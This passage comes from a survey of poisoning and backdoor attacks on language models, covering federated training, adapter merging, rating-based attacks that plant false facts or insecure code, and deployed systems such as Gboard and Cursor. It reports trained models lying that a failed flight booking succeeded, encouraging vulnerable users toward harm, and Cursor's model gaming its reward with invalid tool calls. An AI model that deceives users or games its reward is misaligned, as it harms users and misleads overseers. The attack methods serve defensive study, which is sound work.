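Other results were less complete. The abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10%, but Llama 2 still answered 21% of dangerous requests with one trigger and refused 18% of ordinary requests with another. For film reviews, the model gave the attacker's answer 29% to 50% of the time, but the rate was about the same without the trigger, so these were mostly the model's ordinary mistakes.

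The evidence that FedGraph keeps the model useful is weak. The paper reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. It was about 353 with FedGraph and 256,000 with plain averaging. The second figure is larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models, so the plainly averaged model did worse than random guessing. Something probably went wrong in the training or the measurement.

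This method could have particular trouble with a lone attacker. In the example where honest clients had no links, a single attacker would have none either, so its three numbers would match theirs. Several attackers could also try to make their updates less alike, for instance by each adding different changes that don't affect the backdoor.

### Attacks built to resemble honest updates

Cai and colleagues designed an untargeted attack that imitates honest updates. The attackers collect some honest clients' updates, train a neural network to learn how the values in them vary together, and use it to generate hostile updates with similar patterns. They then repeatedly adjust these updates to increase the shared model's error, with a penalty if an update moves too far from the others or its direction becomes suspicious.

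Cai and colleagues tested the attack on three language models, including Qwen 2.5 and the much smaller DistilBERT. The models sorted news stories and questions by topic. The attack reduced the shared model's accuracy by up to 26% while keeping the malicious updates statistically close to those from honest users.

The attack requires access to other clients' updates, which a client in an ordinary federated system doesn't receive. Secure aggregation would make those updates even harder to get.

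### Honest clients with malicious users

All of these defences try to detect misbehaving clients, but a backdoor doesn't require one. Zhao and colleagues studied companies that collect conversations or question-and-answer pairs from their users and then train a model together. A malicious user gives poisoned examples to one or more of the companies. The companies unknowingly train on these examples and send the resulting updates, as the protocol requires.

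Suppose clean examples don't change a certain weight, while poisoned examples push it up by 1. A company with 10% poisoned data sends an update of about 0.1. If all 25 companies have the same share of poisoned data, they all send about 0.1, so the average, the median and the update Krum selects are all about 0.1 too. The theorems on robust aggregation still hold, because the result is exactly the honest clients' average, but that average contains the backdoor.

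Zhao and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. On three of their four question-answering datasets, the clients split 5,000 training examples, so each had only 200, about 20 of them poisoned. The backdoor made the model end its answer with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The table shows the attack success rate in percent when the trigger was a rare string such as "cf" inserted into the question.

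| Defence | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 78.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Krum | 96.8 | 74.2 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.3 | 90.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 97.1 | 90.6 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| FreqFed | 98.2 | 93.7 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| GraCeFul, run by each client alone | 79.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| ProtegoFed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The robust rules helped in a few other tests, but not consistently enough for an operator to rely on them. When the trigger was a question written in the style of the Bible, the median reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 9% on NQ but left it above 90% on WebQA and FreebaseQA.

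Clients in this setting have an advantage over the server because they can examine their own training data. GraCeFul, a method designed for central training, looks for examples that would change the model in an unusual way. It worked fairly well on three of the datasets in the table but poorly on WebQA. A client with only a small part of the data may have too few examples to tell the clean and poisoned groups apart. If most of a client's examples are poisoned, treating the larger group as clean keeps the poisoned examples.

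ProtegoFed lets clients help one another find backdoor examples without sharing their data. Before training begins, each client computes the gradient that each of its examples would produce in one part of the adapter. It then separates these gradients into low and high frequencies, as audio software does with sound. Backdoor examples tend to stand out at low frequencies because they all train the model to give the same simple response. The client then groups similar examples and sends the server the centre of its largest group.

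The server groups the centres from all the clients and finds the centre of the largest group, which should represent clean data even if a few clients have mostly poisoned examples. It sends this central point back to the clients. Each client adds the point to its own data, groups the examples again and keeps only those in the same group as the point.

In the main tests, with four kinds of trigger on each dataset, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero every time. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. In the worst case, roughly a quarter of the examples it removed were clean, and it missed 8% of the poisoned ones, which left less than 1% of the training data poisoned. In a separate test, the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's data was poisoned.

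That 2% is a share of the examples, and the share of users who are malicious could be much smaller. If 0.1% of users are malicious and each contributes 20 times as many examples as the average user, they supply about 2% of the data. Limiting how much each person can contribute would therefore help, and a company that holds the data can enforce such a limit itself.

ProtegoFed's results are strong, but every backdoor in the main tests produced the same sentence about a link, a pattern the method is good at finding. The harmful answers used by Ye and colleagues differ from each other, so they might not form such a clear group. The method also relies on every client filtering its data honestly. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence against hostile clients, such as FreqFed.

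### Adapters that are harmless until someone merges them

People also merge adapters outside federated learning. A company might add or average the weights of two adapters trained by different people, one for medical questions and one for customer service. The combination can be harmful even if each adapter passes every test on its own.

Suppose that raising one weight by 4 makes a model answer dangerous requests. An attacker publishes one adapter with *B* = 4 and *A* = 0, and another with *B* = 0 and *A* = 4. Both products are 0, so a model with either adapter behaves exactly like the original. Averaging the matrices separately gives *B* = 2 and *A* = 2, whose product is 4. In general, for two adapters,

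$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2}{4}.$$

The terms *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> exist only in the merged model, so nobody could have tested them before the merge. Two hostile clients could use the same trick in a federated round if the server averages the matrices separately. A server that clipped the products *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> would measure a length of zero for both.

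Combining the products avoids this problem, but adapters that are safe alone can still be unsafe together. For example, a model might refuse any request whose internal score is above 0, and a certain dangerous request might score 1. If two adapters each lower that score by 0.6, the model still refuses with either one alone (0.4) but answers when both are added (−0.2). The people who trained the adapters need not be malicious, since they may only have wanted the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. Averaging the two changes instead of adding them would keep the score at 0.4 but halve the adapters' useful effects.

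These invented numbers show that the merged model needs its own safety test, but not how often real adapters interact like this. Testing every possible combination in advance quickly becomes impractical, because 20 adapters can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### From ten clients to millions of users

Ten clients is a realistic number for a group of hospitals or companies, and four compromised members would be extreme but possible. We can infer much less from these experiments about a service with millions of users.

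With ten clients, a single hostile one makes up 10% of the total. That is 100 times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones, and 1,000 times their figure for crafted updates. When the server selects three clients per round, each hostile client selected has a third of the influence on that round, compared with a thousandth in a round of 1,000. Ye and colleagues ran tests with 100 clients, but 30 were hostile, so those tests don't show how well attacks work at a realistic share.

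None of these experiments measured how the damage changes as the hostile share falls from 10% to 0.1%, and it may not shrink in proportion. As with backdoors on rare inputs, honest training may do little to counteract the attack, since few users will have conversations in which a model refuses to explain how to make a particular poison.

The defences may also work differently at that scale. In a test where three of ten clients take part in each round, each client takes part about 30 times in 100 rounds, so two versions of Safe-FedLLM can build up a record of its behaviour. They would have no such record for a user who takes part only once. Honest users would also be far more varied than clients whose data come from one or two public collections. A classifier might mistake a novelist writing about a murder or a nurse asking about overdoses for an attacker if its training data included nothing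 similar.

When attackers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of the users a server excludes are honest. If FedGraph's average detection rates held for a million users, 1,000 of them hostile, the server would exclude about 955 attackers and 23,000 honest users, so about 96% of those excluded would be honest.

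## Experiments on poisoning a language model through its users' feedback

A user of a chat assistant controls only the prompt and the rating, but experiments since 2024 have shown that a model can learn false or harmful behaviour from users' ratings, sometimes even when every user is sincere.

### How a rating changes the model

In the older form of preference tuning, the company uses people's ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate any answer. It then trains the language model to score well with the reward model. Two newer methods, KTO and DPO, train the language model on the ratings directly. Both compare the model in training, *π<sub>θ</sub>*, with a frozen copy from before training, *π*<sub>ref</sub>. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, they calculate

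$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the frozen copy gives an answer with probability 0.5 and the new model gives it with probability 0.6, *r* is log 1.2, or about 0.18. KTO needs only single answers with a thumbs-up (*f* = 1) or a thumbs-down (*f* = −1), and training reduces the loss

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[r(x,y) - z_0(x)]\big).$$

Here *σ* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *β* is a fixed setting, and *z*<sub>0</sub> measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted from the frozen copy's. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. DPO needs pairs in which someone preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, and its loss is −log *σ*(*β*[*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)]). Neither formula depends on who gave the rating or why.

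### Asking the model to flip a coin

Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether ratings could teach a model about an invented animal called a wag. Their prompt told the model to flip a coin and reply either that a wag is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker upvoted the first reply and downvoted the second.

A simplified calculation shows why a coin flip works well. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability *p*. The attacker can upvote the false answer only when it appears, a share *p* of the time. Each upvote also has less effect as *p* approaches 1, roughly in proportion to 1 − *p*, because an answer that is already almost certain can't become much more likely. The average effect per prompt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01 or *p* = 0.99.

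Real models follow the instruction well enough for an attacker to collect false answers. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion weights, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr, the 7-billion-weight model in the main experiments, included the false answer in 68% of its replies, often with extra text around it. If a model gives the false answer half the time, an attacker needs about 200 prompts to collect 100 false answers.

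Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ratings. They assembled the poisoned examples with a script that paired coin-flip prompts with prepared answers and ratings, so they did not test the full process of collecting feedback from users of a live product.

The researchers tested the model by asking which of two statements about wags was correct. Before the attack, it chose the false one 5% of the time. Afterwards it chose the false one 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of each coin-flip prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the plain coin-flip prompt left the model about equally likely to choose either statement, while adding the question made it choose the false one more often than the true one. The model's score on a short test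 of general knowledge hardly changed.

The same method made the model choose false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, 81% of the time, compared with 34% for the unpoisoned model.

### When the model answers in its own words

People rarely ask a chat assistant to choose between two prepared statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions such as "What is a Wag?", attempts to teach the model false facts mostly failed. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model kept giving its original answers about both wags and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

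A test with a stronger attacker showed that the training method can teach facts. The researchers put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. With the same 200 poisoned examples, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers. Learning from the coin-flip prompt apparently carries over much better to a multiple-choice question, which also offers two prepared sentences, than to an open one.

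Insecure code was the exception. The attacker asked for a program to fetch data from a cryptocurrency exchange, with a coin flip deciding whether it should include `verify=False`. That setting turns off the check that the program is connected to the real exchange, so someone on the same network could intercept the data. After training, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions had the flaw, and it chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions. The paper doesn't report how often the unpoisoned model did either, so the size of the attack's effect is unclear. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was easier because the model could already write the program both ways and training only had to change how often it produced each, whereas wags were new to it.

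| Target | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% to 65% | Mostly unchanged; 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Mostly unchanged |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. The paper gives 11% for multiple-choice questions about the invented animals and 5% for open ones, but it is unclear whether these are rates or increases over the original model. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those under KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the KTO figures of 51% to 65%.

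Their results are most worrying for a coding assistant trained on single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They are much weaker evidence that a few hundred ratings could make a large chat model tell ordinary users that wags exist, because the two models had only 7 billion weights and the experiments included none of the filters a company might use. Filtering out identical prompts wouldn't be enough, since the attack worked at least as well when the researchers varied the wording, for example by asking for a random bit instead of a coin flip.

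### Whether honest feedback dilutes the poison

In the tests with false news, adding honest ratings did surprisingly little to reduce the effect of poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time in multiple-choice questions.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that all the poisoned examples push the model the same way, while the clean ones are mostly about other subjects. For example, an upvote for a good recipe doesn't correct a lie about the S&P 500. This resembles the federated backdoors that survived because honest clients had no similar examples. But the clean data in these tests came from a general collection. In a real product, many users would ask about the stock market and upvote true answers, so a lie about a popular subject might be harder to maintain than the tests suggest.

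Experiments with poisoned documents give stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed at 100, 250 or 500 while the amount of clean text grew with the model. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

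The backdoor worked in every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the required percentage fell by a factor of more than 20 while the required number stayed about the same.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught two other behaviours. One trigger made a model switch from English to German, and another made it answer dangerous requests that it would normally refuse. For the second behaviour, in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, they fitted a formula for the attack success rate with *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

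$$\text{success} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

With 30 poisoned examples, this formula gives about 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for one of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be trusted for much larger datasets. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, reducing the size of the training steps by a factor of 16 raised that number from 20 to 90.

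These backdoors were fairly easy to remove. When all the poisoned fine-tuning examples came first, later training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the rate to below 30%. The researchers knew which behaviour to correct, though, and a company usually wouldn't. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training.

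A trigger's effect is unusually hard to dilute, because no honest document contains the trigger. Planting false beliefs about familiar things may take far more poison. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained models further on false statements, and one that had answered "puck" to a question then answered "ball". The rate of false answers passed 55% at the two highest levels of poisoning, 0.9 and 1.0, and peaked at about 64% in a model with 7 billion weights. This result is much closer to Hillel and colleagues' failures on open questions than to the result with 250 documents.

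The figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to ratings, because Souly and colleagues' attacker writes all of the poisoned text, whereas a user rates text that the model wrote.

### Earlier attackers who wrote the answers

Researchers first studied poisoned fine-tuning by attackers who could write training examples themselves. Souly and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to give arbitrary words and phrases negative associations. The same year, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used to train a reward model. In 2024, Fu and colleagues built a benchmark of attacks on preference tuning, including DPO, and again found them feasible. Hillel and colleagues point out that such attackers typically controlled both the question and the answer.

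That extra control may explain some of the weak results under DPO. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), attackers created preference pairs to make models that process both images and text give misleading answers about whether foods were healthy. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on a model with 2 billion weights and 87% on one with 8 billion. DPO therefore does not protect against someone who can write the training pairs, such as a dishonest contractor. The models and tasks differ too much from those of Hillel and colleagues to show how much of the gap in results comes from the attacker's extra control.

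### Harm from sincere ratings

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from users whose ratings are sincere. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which already had safety training. Another language model played the users. The researchers collected its positive and negative reactions, trained Llama 3 on them with KTO, and repeated this several times.

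In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users considering drugs, violence or theft rated encouragement highly, and the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

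Most real users would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their personalities in the conversation and behaved well with everyone else.

Hypothetical ratings show why training favours this. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the opposite. A model then averages −0.96 if it encourages everyone, 0.96 if it always gives good advice, and 1 if it encourages only the vulnerable users and gives the rest good advice. The honest majority's ratings stop the model from harming the majority but don't protect the other 2%.

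The result is much like a backdoor triggered by a vulnerable user's personality. Robust aggregation would probably not help, because the harmful ratings come from users who are rating honestly.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in several settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

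Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Another language model could recognise the most blatant harm when it read the conversations, but only someone with access to the kinds of conversation used in training would know which kinds to check.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Its descriptions of vulnerable people may be much easier to recognise than what a real person would write, although the researchers report that the targeting still appeared when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible. They also acknowledge that they used one unrealistic setting, in which users who took harmful advice then had a good experience and gave better ratings.

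### When users thank the model for failing

Users can also mislead a model by being polite. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small assistants with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. The assistants worked for simulated users by day and trained an adapter each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Most of the 127 training runs used an online shop, where the assistant had to buy what the user asked for. The table shows average scores out of 100 after 14 days, grouped by who decided which attempts to learn from.

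| Basis for choosing attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

Models that evaluated their own output improved for about a week and then got worse. In year-long runs, those that also received the user's reaction ended at an average of 5, below where they had started.

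Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret the user's words. Some simulated users thanked the assistant warmly for trying, then left without buying anything. One version of the interpreter classified these conversations as successes. In three of the five runs with that version, the assistant almost stopped buying anything and its score collapsed to between 0 and 3 after it learned from only one to three such failures on the first night.

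An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. When users complained politely or gave thanks after a failed attempt, it misread the feedback as success 1% of the time, compared with 16% before. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although failed attempts made up at most 10% of what they learned from. The cause is unknown. Learning from only about two attempts a day might explain the fall, but Kongsilp points out that other runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks.

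Better interpretation of feedback can't help when users don't know what the assistant did. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see the database the assistant was changing, so they often sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrong. About 80% of the conversations that the 1.7-billion-weight model learned from were failures, and its success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Learning only from true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes were in one kind of task. With three runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

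Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, assistants that learned from more failures generally ended with lower scores. Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because an assistant that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

The shop assistants that relied on the interpreter learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so a single mistake could ruin them. An isolated misunderstanding would have much less effect if a company trained on millions of conversations. But if customers usually thank the assistant when a hidden step has failed, their errors all bias the training in the same direction, and adding more customers won't cancel them out.

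### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

When a company keeps updating its model, an attacker can test each new version and adjust the next batch of ratings, which the attacks above didn't do. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) worked out how to limit the damage from an attacker who sees everything the system has learned so far and can respond at every step.

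In their setting, the model's weights *θ* change after each new example. With a fixed probability *ε*, the attacker chooses that example from an allowed set *A*. Write *ℓ*(*θ*) for the harm that a model with weights *θ* does, and *θ′* for the weights after the next example. Then for any function *λ* of the weights, the attacker's long-run average harm is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\; z\in A}\; \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta) \,\Big\},$$

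where *z* is the attacker's example and "sup" means the largest value the expression can approach.

One can think of *λ* as the future harm stored in the current weights. The formula limits the harm done now plus the expected change in stored harm. Over many steps the changes in *λ* largely cancel, which leaves a limit on the average harm.

Suppose the system tracks an average rating, and each new rating *z* between −1 and 1 moves its estimate a small fraction *η* of the way towards *z*. Honest ratings average 0.2, and 1% of ratings are hostile. The attacker wants the estimate to be as high as possible, so *ℓ*(*θ*) = *θ*. Choosing *λ*(*θ*) = *θ*/*η* makes *θ* cancel out of the formula, leaving 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208. The long-run average of the estimate can't exceed 0.208, however the attacker adapts.

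The theorem covers any learning method that updates this way, but applying it requires finding a useful *λ* and computing the largest value over every possible setting of the weights. Bose and colleagues did this for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, with noise or a penalty on large weights as the defence. They leave other kinds of model to future work. For a language model, the computation would have to cover every possible setting of billions of weights.

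The guarantee also depends on knowing *ε*. If the attacker opens enough extra accounts to supply 5% of the ratings instead of 1%, the limit in the example rises from 0.208 to 0.24.

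## What deployed systems report

Most of the public evidence about deployed systems comes from the companies that run them, and outsiders can check few of the figures.

### Google's keyboard

Google has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks of 2.4 to 6.4 million weights that suggest the next word or re-rank the words a user may have meant. By then, Google had trained and deployed more than twenty of them with user-level differential privacy. Each training round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones, and a phone usually had to wait two to six days before taking part again.

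In live tests, the private models did about as well as the non-private neural networks they replaced. Brazilian users picked the suggested word 0.18% more often than before, and US users 0.39% less often.

Google trains a separate model for each language and country, so each model draws on far fewer phones than Gboard's billion installations. The table shows some of the next-word models. The privacy loss *ρ* is related to *ε*, and smaller values again mean more privacy. The last column applies Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit of 0.01% for crafted updates.

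| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could join | Privacy loss *ρ* | 0.01% of phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 83 |
| English (UK) | 2.38 million | 980 | 4 | 0.48 | 238 |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 1,660 |

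At the earlier price of $25 a phone, 83 phones would cost about $2,100. Even 1% of the phones used to train the Portuguese model would cost only about $210,000, although the attacker would still have to alter the software on each. A round of 6,500 phones would then include about 65 controlled by the attacker.

The privacy guarantees offer little formal protection against such an attacker. For seven models that re-rank words, Xu and colleagues report *ε* between 5.1 and 9.6. By the formula given earlier, a single attacker could multiply the probability of an unwanted outcome by a factor of between 170 and 14,000. The clipping and noise behind those guarantees probably protect the model better than the formula guarantees. The noise is scaled to seven times the maximum length of one phone's update, so it would hide a lone attacker's push, but the combined push of 65 phones would far exceed it.

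That assumes the attackers' updates are clipped. In Xu and colleagues' published algorithm, each phone clips its own update before sending it, and they state that their privacy guarantee holds for well-behaved clients. An attacker's phone could skip the clipping, and under secure aggregation the server couldn't detect this, because the algorithm includes no proof of an update's length. Only two of the models used secure aggregation, partly because it made training notably slower.

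Google also tries to keep altered software out. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that each request from a phone carries an attestation token, which Google uses to check that the client is intact and to block botnets. This makes it harder for one program to pose as thousands of phones, but it doesn't stop the owner of a genuine phone from typing nonsense into it.

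*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production Gboard language model that learns from user data now uses federated learning with differential privacy.

### Training inside trusted hardware

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates. Google's servers then do all the training inside trusted hardware. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use the data. The hardware releases the decryption keys only to those programs, so Google's engineers can see the trained model but not what users typed.

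| | Earlier system | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone sends | An update | Encrypted training data |
| Phones used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Most rounds one phone joined, English model, first 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy loss *ρ*, English models compared in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and how often users changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

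Daly and colleagues present the system as an advance in privacy, but it should also make poisoning harder. Because phones upload data instead of writing their own updates, an attacker can still use data poisoning but not model poisoning. The program in the trusted hardware computes the updates, so it can also clip them without interference from the phones.

The new system also removes an advantage attackers had in selection. In the earlier one, phones available more often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be chosen. Of 35.5 million phones available while Google trained a Japanese model, 20.5 million never received a training task. Attackers could have improved their phones' chances of selection by leaving them plugged in and connected to wi-fi all day. With trusted hardware, the program collects the data first and can use every phone's contribution equally often.

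An attacker's phone can still upload invented sentences, and Google's engineers can't read them. A program inside the hardware could in principle filter out suspicious repetition, but Daly and colleagues don't describe one. They mention poisoning only in connection with OpenFL, an Intel system that checks what code the clients ran.

Outsiders can read the published programs and verify how they protect privacy, which they could not do for the server's part of the old system. However, Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. The reported gains in speed and accuracy are Google's own figures. So far, the system has trained only models of up to 10 million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of the language models in the fine-tuning experiments.

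### Apple's systems

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists Google, Apple and Meta as operators of production systems. In Meta's system, each phone computes an update and sends it whenever it is ready, and trusted hardware on the server combines the updates.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple first built to test settings on users' own devices and later extended to federated learning. In one case, phones tried different settings for ranking news stories and reported how well each predicted which stories their owners had opened. The server then narrowed the range of settings and repeated the test. The tuned settings raised the number of articles people viewed per day by almost 2%.

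An attacker could interfere with this kind of tuning without crafting an update, by having a phone report a near-zero error for a bad setting. The server looks for groups of settings with the lowest average error, so a few such false reports might steer it to the wrong group.

Apple has used federated learning proper for its keyboard and for recognising spoken trigger words. Each phone adds noise to its update and encrypts it. The server decrypts the updates in memory, averages them and adds more noise. Apple decided against secure aggregation, whose overhead, according to Paulik and colleagues, limits rounds to hundreds of devices. Its server can therefore briefly inspect individual updates and could clip or filter them, but Paulik and colleagues describe only averaging. Like Google, Apple accepts only devices that pass an attestation check, and it also requires their owners to opt in.

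Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, trained an app-selection model in this way. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, they report that it can adapt as people's habits change.

Apple is more cautious with its large language models, and says it doesn't train the foundation models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on users' private data or interactions. To learn what people write emails about, it generates synthetic emails and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices whose users have opted in. Each device finds which synthetic email is closest to a sample of its user's real ones and reports the answer with noise added. Apple then uses the synthetic emails selected most often, and variations on them, to test or train its models.

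This limits an attacker far more than ordinary federated learning does. Someone who controls many devices could make emails about tennis look more common than they are, but couldn't put their own sentence into the training data, because Apple's software generates all the candidates. But Apple also learns much less from each user.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Daly and colleagues report how often anyone has tried to poison Gboard or whether any attempt has succeeded. Little can be inferred from this omission.

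According to Zhang and colleagues, Google's federated service doesn't log individual updates or let anyone see them. It also discards each phone's IP address and attestation token before it combines the updates. If somebody found a backdoor in the keyboard, engineers could test any copies of the model they had saved from different rounds to see when the backdoor appeared, but they would have no record of which phones had planted it.

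They would also have to notice the backdoor first. Google's live tests measure typing speed and accepted suggestions, and a keyboard that recommended one company's product after a rare phrase would score the same on them as one without the backdoor.

A company's silence is stronger evidence that its product hasn't been poisoned if the company would be likely to detect an attack and announce it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has been poisoned. If the company would detect and announce 90% of successful attacks, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If it would detect and announce only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The second case seems closer to the truth for a well-made backdoor in a system that hides users' updates. Silence is better evidence against crude attacks, since users would probably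 complain about a keyboard that suggested gibberish.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor holds its users' data centrally, so it can examine that data later. In a post describing some of the company's findings, Jackson and colleagues report testing their method on Composer 1.5, a version of Cursor's coding model. Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model's response time fell by 10.3%. The post does not include sample sizes or margins of error.

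Cursor's five-hour release cycle lets it train each version on conversations that the same version produced, or nearly so. Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench.

The post also describes two occasions when the model learned to exploit its reward during training. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had written an invalid call, so the model wasn't penalized for failing a task if it had written one. The model learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

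In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. A bad edit lowered the reward, but asking a question did not, so the model learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

Nobody attacked the system in either case. Cursor could catch both problems largely because they affected something it was already measuring. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails them. That is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for a security flaw that the user can't see, such as the disabled connection check that Hillel and colleagues taught a model to write.

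The post doesn't discuss hostile users. A user who wanted to spread insecure code could ask for it and keep the result, and Cursor might count that as a success. At one release every five hours, an attack that went unnoticed for two days could influence nine or ten successive versions, each collecting the data for the next. Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each would learn from fewer people, so a single hostile user would have more influence.

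Cursor had already used live training for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

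$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Deploying a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

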